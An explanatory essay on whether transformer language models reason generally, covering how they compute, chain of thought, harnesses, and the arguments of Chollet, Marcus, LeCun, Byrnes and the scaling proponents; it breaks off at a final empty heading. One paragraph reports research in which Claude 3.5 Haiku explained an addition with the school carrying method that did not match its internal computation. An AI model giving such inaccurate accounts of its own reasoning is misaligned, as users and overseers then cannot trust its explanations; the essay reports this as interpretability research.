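# Are current deep-learning systems general reasoners, and what evidence would settle it?

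## What general reasoning means and how these systems work

General reasoning is the ability to think through problems carefully, step by step, even when they are unlike any met before. Researchers disagree about whether today's leading artificial intelligence systems have it. These systems are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing is likely to continue. People now use them to answer questions, write software and do mathematics. They manage many hard tasks and still fail at some easy ones. Some researchers take the failures as a sign that the design rules out careful thought about new problems, however large the systems grow. Others expect the failures to disappear, as earlier ones have. Much of the disagreement arises because people test different things and call them all general reasoning.

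### How a transformer produces a token

Language models are built with deep learning, which uses neural networks made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. Most leading models use the same kind of network, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts.

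A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the input into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through the network's layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. The layer then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the lengthened text. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred forward passes.

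The stack has the same number of layers for every question. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model therefore cannot adjust the amount of computation in a single pass to the difficulty of the problem.

A single pass can still involve a fair amount of calculation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August. The network turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, all in one pass. It represents each number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on, and adds the remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainders of the sum are 0, 4 and 4, which match 14. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays and ordinary addition. When Goodfire's researchers altered the number inside the network, the month in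 the answer changed to match, but they had to amplify the signals to many times their natural strength. They also describe their account as incomplete.

### Training, prompting and written steps

The weights come from training in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a particular task. Few-shot prompting involves no training, so the weights don't change. The user puts a few solved examples into the input before the new question, and the model follows their pattern.

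A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. Each new token becomes part of the model's input, so later passes can use the results of earlier ones. Nye and colleagues tried this in 2021 and called it a "scratchpad". One of their tasks was to evaluate small polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. A model with 137 billion weights and four solved examples in its prompt got 8.8% right when it had to answer at once, and 20.1% when it first wrote down the value of each term. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on the task, got 31.8% without the written steps and 50.7% with them. These scores are low by today's standards, but the gains required no change to the architecture.

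Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to produce such steps routinely. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers. The chains of steps can be very long. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one visual puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

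A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies memory, tools and repeated calls. On its own, a model takes text in, puts text out and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness provides the loop by running the programs or searches specified in the model's output, feeding the results back in, and controlling when to stop. Some writers call all or part of this software scaffolding. A harness can have a large effect on performance. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness from the firm Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

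### Three things that go by the name of "the model"

When someone reports that a model cannot do something, "model" may mean a single forward pass, the model writing out its reasoning over many passes, or the model inside a harness. The difference matters in arithmetic, for example.

A language model writes the first digit of an answer first, but in addition that digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. In 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, the units add up to 13, so 1 carries to the next column. Every other column adds up to 9, which becomes 10 with the carry, so the carrying continues to the leftmost column and the answer is 1,000,000,003. If the second number ended in 4 instead of 8, nothing would carry and the answer would be 999,999,999.

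Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, examined how small models answer such sums when they must do so immediately. Two of them, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, write numbers one digit at a time, and their behaviour fitted a simple rule that predicts a carry using only the next column to the right. If that column adds up to 8 or less, there is no carry; if it adds up to 10 or more, there is one; if it adds up to exactly 9, the model has to guess. In 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so under this rule the first digit of the answer is a guess between 3 and 4.

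Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time, very close to what they measured, but their calculation treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95%. The measured accuracy was 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral when the prompt held no solved example, so the fit is rougher than it first appears. Their tests on sums sorted by carrying pattern are better evidence, because first-digit errors were concentrated in sums whose middle column added up to 9.

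They describe the limitation as fundamental. It does not hold for transformers in general. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines small transformers trained on arithmetic, and these do resolve a carry across a run of 9s. The network computes each column's own carry on the spot, then works out how the carries chain together when it comes to the answer. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a network of only two layers that learned to carry and reached perfect accuracy on four-digit sums. The one-column rule is something that Mistral and Gemma picked up in training, and other training produces something better. (How far one pass can go in principle is a matter for theorems.)

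A model can also write out the steps of a sum. In the layout that Nye and colleagues used, it starts with the last column, writes down the 3 and a carry of 1, and moves left. Each step has to cover only one column, because the carry is in the text, where the next pass can use it. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to a billion weights on sums of one to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten. On the longer sums, the models failed completely without written steps, but with written steps, larger models did better than smaller ones. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) gets a model to work this way without fine-tuning, using few-shot prompts in which sums such as 128 + 367 appear with every carry written out.

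A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match its internal computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

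With a harness, the system can easily do the long sum. The model writes a line of code, the harness runs it, and the result comes back as text. But whether the system reasoned its way to the answer is debatable, since the model only recognised a sum and copied the digits correctly.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to written-out reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a single pass. If a model fails only when it must answer immediately, the failure is therefore weak evidence that it isn't a general reasoner, because nobody uses it that way.

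### Two definitions

The definition at the head of this section comes from *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), by the AI safety writer eggsyntax. It requires careful, precise, step-by-step thinking and the ability to apply it in novel situations. Under this definition, generality is a matter of degree, and eggsyntax grants that people without tools are not fully general either. For example, they struggle to play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their heads.

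In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected that the field measured skill at particular tasks. Developers can produce high skill at nearly any task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice data. Skill at chess is evidence that a person can learn other things, because people have to learn the game, but it isn't evidence of this in a chess program. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its starting knowledge, its experience and how far the new situations differ from the old. By this definition, if two systems have the same starting knowledge and the same practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

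His formal version separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network for one game is a skill program. By this definition, a language model with frozen weights seems to be a skill program, like the chess program, rather than an intelligent system, like the person who learned chess. Few-shot prompting makes the classification less clear, since a frozen model can take up a new task from examples in its input.

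The definitions differ over what counts as success. For eggsyntax, it would be enough for a system to solve, carefully and correctly, problems with no close relatives in its training data, however much data that was. It is hard to tell which problems those are, and eighteen months after the original essay, eggsyntax still knew of no good account of what lies inside or outside a language model's training data. Chollet's standard is stricter, requiring a system to learn an unfamiliar kind of task from about as little experience as a person needs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that adding training data does little to meet this standard, and that a test built on one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. If a system trained on all published mathematics proved an important new theorem, that would be strong evidence of general reasoning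 in eggsyntax's sense, but almost no evidence about whether the system learns as efficiently as Chollet requires.

### Fixed and contingent limits

Under any definition of general reasoning, a failure may reflect either a fixed limit or a contingent one. A fixed limit is a failure that no amount of scale, training, thinking time or tools will remove while the basic design stays the same. Asserting one means claiming that there is some class of tasks at which every model of that design fails, including models nobody has built, whatever their weights or harness. A contingent limit belongs to a particular model or way of using it, and changing the model or method can remove it without a change of design. Reports of failure directly describe only the models and methods that someone has tried. Even a large number of them does not establish a fixed limit, but one model of that design succeeding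 at the tasks is enough to refute the claim.

Some failures come from faulty tasks rather than from either kind of limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is usually faulty.

The phrase "basic design" also needs a definition, because the design keeps changing. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which three of every four attention layers use a variant of the standard mechanism that needs less computation. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. It seems reasonable to count both as relatives of the transformer. But anyone who claims a fixed limit has to say which features of the design it depends on, or it will be unclear whether the claim applies to the next variant.

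The dispute has three main positions. The first is that the limit is built in, because the systems match new problems against a vast stock of old ones, and making them larger won't enable them to think carefully about something truly new. The second is that more scale, better training, longer thinking or tools can remove the limits, a view eggsyntax reached in *General Reasoning in LLMs* after starting out undecided. The third is that the systems already reason as generally as people do, since human reasoning also breaks down on long or unfamiliar problems.

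## The view that the limit is built in

Several researchers hold that the design of today's systems rules out general reasoning, but they expect the systems to fail on different kinds of problems. François Chollet expected them to fail on problems that don't closely resemble any in the training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects unreliable answers even to easy questions once the inputs differ enough from the training examples. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects the systems to have trouble with the physical world. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects them to have trouble with subjects that require learning a long series of new concepts. A system could succeed in any one of these areas and fail in the others.

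Similar doubts were common until recently. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 survey of 475 experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as broadly capable as a person. But the question was about scale, so someone who expected the same design to succeed with better training could have given the same answer.

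### Chollet on stored patterns

Until 2024, Chollet argued roughly that pretraining fills a model with patterns, including small reusable procedures, and that the model answers a question by retrieving the patterns that fit and blending them. Because its weights no longer change, he argued, it can't work out a procedure that it doesn't already hold in some form. On this view, a bigger model holds more patterns and answers more questions, but new situations keep arising that resemble none of them. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* (2025) reports that he compares skill to driving on an existing road network, and intelligence to building roads to new places. He attributed models' improvement at their weak points to human annotators, who patched individual failures without fixing the general weakness.

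François Chollet's main evidence was ARC-AGI, his own test of unfamiliar puzzles, on which much larger models scored barely better than smaller ones. But his argument assumes that a model with frozen weights can't form new procedures. If a model can put together a new procedure while it is answering, the number of procedures it has stored doesn't settle whether it can reason generally. Chollet would be wrong if a transformer with fixed weights solved problems unlike its training data.

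OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came close to doing so at the end of 2024, when a specialised version matched human performance on the first ARC-AGI test. Chollet changed his mind about such models. In a January 2025 post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that passing the test means a system "exhibits non-zero fluid intelligence" (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), but shows little about how intelligent the system is.

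Chollet now contrasts pretraining with "test-time adaptation", his name for methods that let a system adjust itself to the task at hand. Some of these methods retrain the weights on each puzzle, but a chain of thought doesn't change them. The success of o3 therefore didn't require a new architecture, and the limit Chollet had described doesn't seem to be built in, at least for puzzles of that kind. However, OpenAI had adapted the model to the test, so it's unclear how new the puzzles were to it.

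His remaining objection is narrower. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by measurable likeness, as when someone recognises a face, and deep learning does this well. The other finds the same structure in procedures that look nothing alike, and he thinks deep learning often falters there, even on simple tasks such as sorting a list. He wants to combine the two. A neural network would suggest promising pieces of program, and a search procedure would assemble them into a complete program for the task and save any useful new pieces in a library. Without the network's suggestions, the search would have far too many combinations to try.

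By 2026 he had largely dropped the "never". According to the description of his interview that year on the podcast Lightcone, he explains why general intelligence "may require a fundamentally different approach". According to Summify's summary of what appears to be the same interview, he predicts AGI by 2030 and presents program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, as a more efficient path to it. He credits the success of coding agents to rewards that a computer can check, such as software tests, and not necessarily to higher fluid intelligence. This explanation implies that agents will be weaker in fields without such checks, so equally strong performance there would be evidence against it.

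The foundation behind ARC-AGI has also changed its target. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, will focus on an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. Invention is a harder standard than the one Chollet's original argument set, so a model's failure to meet it would not show that the argument was right after all.

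### Marcus on variables

Marcus's objection predates transformers. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that much of human thought depends on variables, placeholders that accept anything of the right kind. Someone who grasps the rule "the output is the same as the input" can apply it to a number they have never seen. Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it tended to answer 1110. Each output digit had its own weights, and training had only pushed the last digit towards 0, so training on more even numbers would not have helped.

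He concluded from this that reliable generalisation needs operations on variables, and that a network without them, whatever its size, will learn correlations among its examples that may fail anywhere outside their range. The weak point is the assumption that training cannot produce such operations in a network that starts without them. The assumption held for the copying network, because nothing it learned about one digit carried over to another. But a transformer applies the same weights at every position, and attention can copy a token from one place to another more or less regardless of what the token is. The 2001 demonstration therefore doesn't directly apply to transformers, and the case against them needs separate evidence.

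Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, offered some evidence for this view. They described the workings of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, as "a massive act of cutting and pasting". In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it; GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." GPT-3 had learned from about a hundred times as much text as its predecessor, GPT-2, but they found the same kinds of mistake in both. They concluded that more data would bring fluency but not trustworthy intelligence. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague ran a fairly small number of prompts for them. They also compared only two models, neither of which had the later training that produces reasoning models.

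Marcus's claim is about reliability, so a few impressive successes can't refute it. A model would refute it by applying simple rules almost without error to inputs far outside its training range, without using an outside tool. Nye and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, giving models sums longer than any in their training data. The models succeeded only partly, even when they wrote out their steps. This is about what Marcus would predict, though the models were tiny by present standards.

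He still expects general intelligence to come from deep learning combined with something else, according to *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander. This approach has some experimental support. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a puzzle solver with no neural network, which searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best neural system, it did better than either did alone. That is a good argument for hybrids, but it doesn't show that networks alone must fail, and other teams' systems scored far higher later in the year.

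Some of those systems are hard to place in Marcus's scheme. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which copies of a language model write, test and revise programs for each puzzle. The programs contain explicit symbols and variables, so Marcus could fairly count this as the hybrid he asked for. But a transformer wrote them, and it has to handle variables rather well to write a correct program for an unfamiliar puzzle. If the hybrid counts in his favour, his limit applies only to a network without tools, and anyone can add tools without changing the network.

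### LeCun on predicting the physical world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, objects to what language models learn to predict, not to neural networks themselves. Text is convenient to predict because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network that has to predict the full frame will either blur the possible futures together or waste capacity on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

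LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. It converts the present scene and the future one into abstract summaries and learns to predict the second summary from the first. The summaries can leave out whatever is unpredictable. A planner could use these predictions to compare the results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun thinks animals and small children have a world model of this sort, and that language models lack one because text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching.

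He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at some 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times the text used to train a large language model of 2024. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is dense with information that people have already selected. Children born blind also receive almost none of those bytes, yet they grow up to reason as well as anyone.

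His second argument is about generating answers one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong beyond repair. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. If this described reasoning models, their long chains of thought would be useless. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens can't repair them, and a reasoning model can reread its steps and correct a mistake.

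The world-model argument is the stronger of the two, but it assumes that no amount of token prediction will yield an adequate model of the physical world, which is difficult to establish. Developers also split images and sound into tokens, so LeCun has to maintain that predicting data piece by piece is the wrong task, whether the data are text, images or sound. A system trained that way would refute him if it could plan physical actions in unfamiliar surroundings as well as a young child. Success in mathematics wouldn't, because mathematical problems are already written in symbols, and a token predictor could excel at them while still failing at physical tasks.

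LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models. In May 2026, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* described him as thinking that the first AGIs may well use deep learning but won't be language models. He therefore proposes a smaller break with current systems than Marcus does.

### Byrnes on new concepts

Byrnes first set out his argument in response to GPT-3, with what he called "very low confidence". He suggested that neural networks can do some kinds of information processing only with an enormous amount of computation. His example was tree search, in which a game program explores possible moves, the replies to them and so on. A general-purpose network could imitate this in principle, but perhaps a million times less efficiently than code written for the job.

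He then proposed that human thought relies on a search that transformers can only approximate. In his account, the brain holds many small predictive models and looks for a combination that fits both the evidence and the person's other beliefs. Someone who hears the phrase "banana blanket" settles on a blanket with pictures of bananas rather than one made of banana peel. People can keep searching when the first attempt fails. Byrnes guessed that a transformer reproduces something like the first tenth of a second of this process and then runs out of layers. It also can't permanently store a new concept while in use.

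Readers replied that people are also very inefficient at running some algorithms. Multiplying even small matrices in one's head is very slow, and experts at mental arithmetic manage it by imagining the beads of an abacus. By that standard, they argued, humans aren't general either. Byrnes answered, correctly, that the example is no evidence either way, because people have no direct access to the machinery of their own brains, just as GPT-3 would do badly if asked to simulate one of its own layers. But the exchange exposed a gap in the argument. A mind can evidently be bad at running many algorithms and still be general, so the argument depends on whether general reasoning needs one of the algorithms that transformers run badly.

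Another reader objected to the example itself, pointing out that researchers had already built networks that carry out a tree search internally. Byrnes conceded that his wording had been too broad. He now claimed that for any *specific* architecture, there are kinds of processing it can perform only extremely inefficiently. This is much easier to accept, and it is probably true of brains too. It implies a limit on general reasoning only if the further premise about the brain's search is also true, and Byrnes called that premise only plausible. In 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume he still agreed with most of the piece.

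His conclusion was firmer by the time of *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), where he writes that language models won't scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever data, training or scaffolding people add. He states this as a belief without arguing for it there, and allows that he could be wrong. He expects, for example, that they will remain unable to take a company from business plan to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. He expects a different kind of algorithm to reach superintelligence, probably within 5 to 25 years, and considers it more dangerous.

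*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) and the discussion below it give the supporting argument, which is more about learning than search. In a thought experiment, a language model is trained on data with all trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or take the subject further.

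Byrnes's reason is that the concepts build on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without understanding matrices. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many of these steps the model can take. Byrnes argues that writing notes doesn't help, because the next pass starts again at the first layer with the same weights, and the model can't understand the notes any better than the textbook. A human student would also be baffled at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed enough for her to understand the same pages.

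One commenter objected that notes do carry the results of later layers back to the beginning, so reinforcement learning might train a model to write several explanations suited to its own early layers and identify which ones work. Byrnes replied that no possible text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra. The commenter agreed that this would rule out such learning, but doubted that it was true. Neither disputed how information flows through the network. The "never" in Byrnes's argument depends on that one claim about what a text can convey, which nobody has proved.

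Byrnes's theory is testable, which is rare in this debate. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he wrote in March 2026. It would be expensive, since it requires training a capable model from scratch, and linear algebra appears throughout science and engineering. He relies instead on indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, models struggle with large, idiosyncratic codebases, and some researchers working on very new ideas find that models fall back on familiar ones. This evidence fits his theory, but it would also fit a milder one, that models can learn from their input but do so inefficiently.

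Frieder's agents are some evidence for the milder theory. They learn the rules of unfamiliar games, with no training on those games, by testing guesses and recording in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. Later calls to the model use these notes successfully. But a puzzle game's rules are fairly shallow, and Byrnes's prediction concerns subjects in which each idea rests on many earlier ones, so mathematics would be a better test. He cited mathematicians' impression that models had not produced useful new conceptual frames, but that was before Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Faisal mentions. Byrnes's view would be compatible with a proof assembled from existing concepts, but not with one in which the model invented a series of new concepts and built each on the last, with its weights unchanged.

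The obstacle Byrnes describes, if real, comes from freezing the weights, so his argument doesn't cover a transformer that keeps updating its weights as it works. He also believes that nobody can turn language models into real continual learners by modifying their later training, but *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* explicitly leaves that question aside.

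## The view that the limits are contingent

People who hold that the limits are contingent can grant that today's systems reason badly about some things. But they expect the failures that Marcus, LeCun and Byrnes describe to disappear as developers make models larger, train them differently or let them use more computation on each answer.

The essayist Gwern put forward the boldest version of the view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 was much the same kind of network as GPT-2, only 117 times larger, but it could pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern argued that intelligence may need little more than simple networks, simple learning methods, varied data and enough computation. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) divided this argument into four steps and accepted all but the last.

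### The four-step argument

The argument starts from a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Gwern measures it in bits per character. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a loss of zero would mean that the model always gave a probability of 100% to the text that came next.

The first step in the argument is that the loss will keep falling as developers add data and computation, even without new ideas. OpenAI fitted a formula to models like GPT-3: loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. Under this formula, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about a tenth.

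According to the second step, the loss could keep falling until a model has captured every pattern in text and only randomness is left. The formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually predict a loss below this floor. Progress might also stop well above the floor, if the remaining patterns are too hard for the models to learn. Nostalgebraist thought there was little evidence either way.

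The third step is that predicting text that well would take most human abilities. Gwern supports this by describing what a model learns as training goes on. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning words brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, each advance in understanding brings only a tiny gain. Always referring to Janelle as "she", instead of picking "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits. The last errors to go would be those that only reasoning about causes or other people's plans could remove. In nostalgebraist's example, a perfect predictor could play every part in a discussion among the world's leading economists, inventing the new arguments each would make.

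Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, near the low end of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by having people guess the next letter. But a model could predict letters better than people do because it knows more names, phrases and styles, and still reason worse than they do. The third step is therefore easier to defend for perfect prediction than for human-level prediction.

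The fourth step is that ability rises fast enough with computation to matter in practice.

### Why the fourth step carries the weight

The first three steps could all be true and have no practical consequences. Someone will build a noticeably more intelligent model if it needs ten times as much computation, but nobody ever will if it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. Nostalgebraist also considered the possibility that the most important abilities appear only with the last reductions in loss, which are too small to measure. Gwern had similar doubts until GPT-3 changed his mind. He had compared the theory to algorithms that are perfect on paper but require a computer bigger than the universe.

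He calculated that GPT-3 had about half the loss of GPT-2, and asked what a further 30% cut would bring, which by the formula would take about a thousand times as much computation. The halving is a mistake, because his figure for GPT-2 is in bits per token and his figure for GPT-3 is in nats per token, and a nat is 1.44 bits. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. Even that is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different collections of text. But the correction helps his case, because the new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than he thought.

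Nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had shown GPT-3 to be much more intelligent than GPT-2. The evidence came mostly from prompting, as in the 2020 dispute over GPT-3's scores, and a model can fail a prompt because it misidentifies the intended task. Larger models are better at identifying the task, so their scores can rise even if they are no better at performing it. He also drew on tens of thousands of samples he had read, many of them from a bot he ran on Tumblr. The larger models went longer without an absurd mistake, but he wrote that when they fail, "they fall exactly as hard". In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing.

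A commenter called janus replied that a hard task may just require going longer without a mistake. In that case, the formula that LeCun used against language models is a reason to expect large gains from small improvements. By that formula, a model that gets 90% of tokens right will almost never finish a 100-token task, but one that gets 99% right will finish 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will finish about 90% of the time. Nostalgebraist answered that the formula gives sudden gains only while accuracy is passing through this narrow range. He also suspected that transformers memorise so much text, in compressed form, that they could keep getting better at imitating abstract reasoning for a long time without learning to reason abstractly.

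He expected larger models to be useful but "banal", and he expected little from their abstract reasoning. When he posted the piece, he called it an unfinished draft that he no longer fully endorsed. The human-level score of a specialised o3 on the first ARC-AGI test is hard to reconcile with his forecast, but it doesn't establish the fourth step as he stated it, because that step concerns pretraining loss. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in a trade newsletter, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, eighteen months of improvement came from later training rather than a lower pretraining loss.

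Current defenders make a broader claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He named seven things that matter, none of them a new architecture: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. Amodei said that pretraining still brings gains, and that performance in mathematics contests and many other tasks also improves steadily with more reinforcement learning.

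### Five kinds of contingent limit

A model may fall short because it has too few parameters (weights), nobody has elicited the ability, its training used unsuitable data or the wrong objective, it had too little computation to work out an answer, or it lacked memory or tools. Researchers have fully or partly overcome a limit of each kind.

The effect of model size is clearest in an experiment from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total without writing out any steps. The models had the plan and all the facts, so the test measured only how reliably they carried out the steps. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, every model above 4 billion parameters was nearly perfect on the first turn, but the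 larger ones kept the total right for many more turns. Still, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Elicitation can make an even bigger difference. In early 2025, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th, with no reasoning allowed. It was right 21% of the time. When the prompt contained the list and the question twice, it was right 97% of the time. Attention draws only on earlier text, so the question can affect how the network processes only the second copy of the list. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length alone wasn't the cause. The weights were the same throughout, so anyone who had tried only the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model. Nostalgebraist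 had warned of this in 2021, writing that "presence is easier to demonstrate than absence".

Unsuitable training is one explanation of the reversal curse. A model that learns that a person wrote a certain book may be unable to name the author when asked who wrote the book. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, blamed the objective of predicting the next token. They found that scale didn't solve the problem, but objectives less tied to one order of the text greatly reduced it. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a remedy that changes the data instead. Software cuts each text into chunks and reverses the order of the chunks, but not of the words inside them. The model then trains on both the original and the reversed text. In fine-tuning on made-up facts, this raised accuracy from 0% to between 70% and 100%.

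*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) objects that such remedies are ad hoc. Ordinary web text contains more than enough examples to show that such relations hold in both directions, so a need for special data suggests that transformers lack some useful built-in tendency. This is a fair reason not to count fixing one failure as progress towards general reasoning. But the same paper found that standard transformers could learn reversal without special data when their inputs represented whole concepts. The difficulty seems to lie in how models form concepts from text rather than in a fixed limit on what transformers can learn.

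Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by putting many words into a single turn and finding the longest sum each model could get right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately, could not manage four steps. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The extra time doesn't account for the whole difference between V3 and R1, because reinforcement learning had also changed R1's weights. But prompting models to write out their steps also helped a good deal, which fits a proof that chain of thought extends what transformers can compute.

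Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) present the clearest case for memory and tools in *Recursive Language Models*. They asked GPT-5 questions about collections of documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, though the model could take in only 272,000 at once. On its own, it scored zero. Their harness stored the documents outside the model and gave it only their length and opening text. GPT-5 then wrote programs to search the text, split it up and pass the pieces to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. This raised the score to 91%.

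GPT-5 also struggled when it had enough room for the input. Another test's input was only 32,000 tokens long, but the answer depended on comparing nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With the harness it scored 58, at about twice the cost, and 76 when the smaller models could make their own calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested the method on DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that deeper chains of calls could lead to redundant work, badly formatted answers and much higher costs. A harness that removes one model's limit may therefore need changes before it helps another.

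### Whether any failure could refute the view

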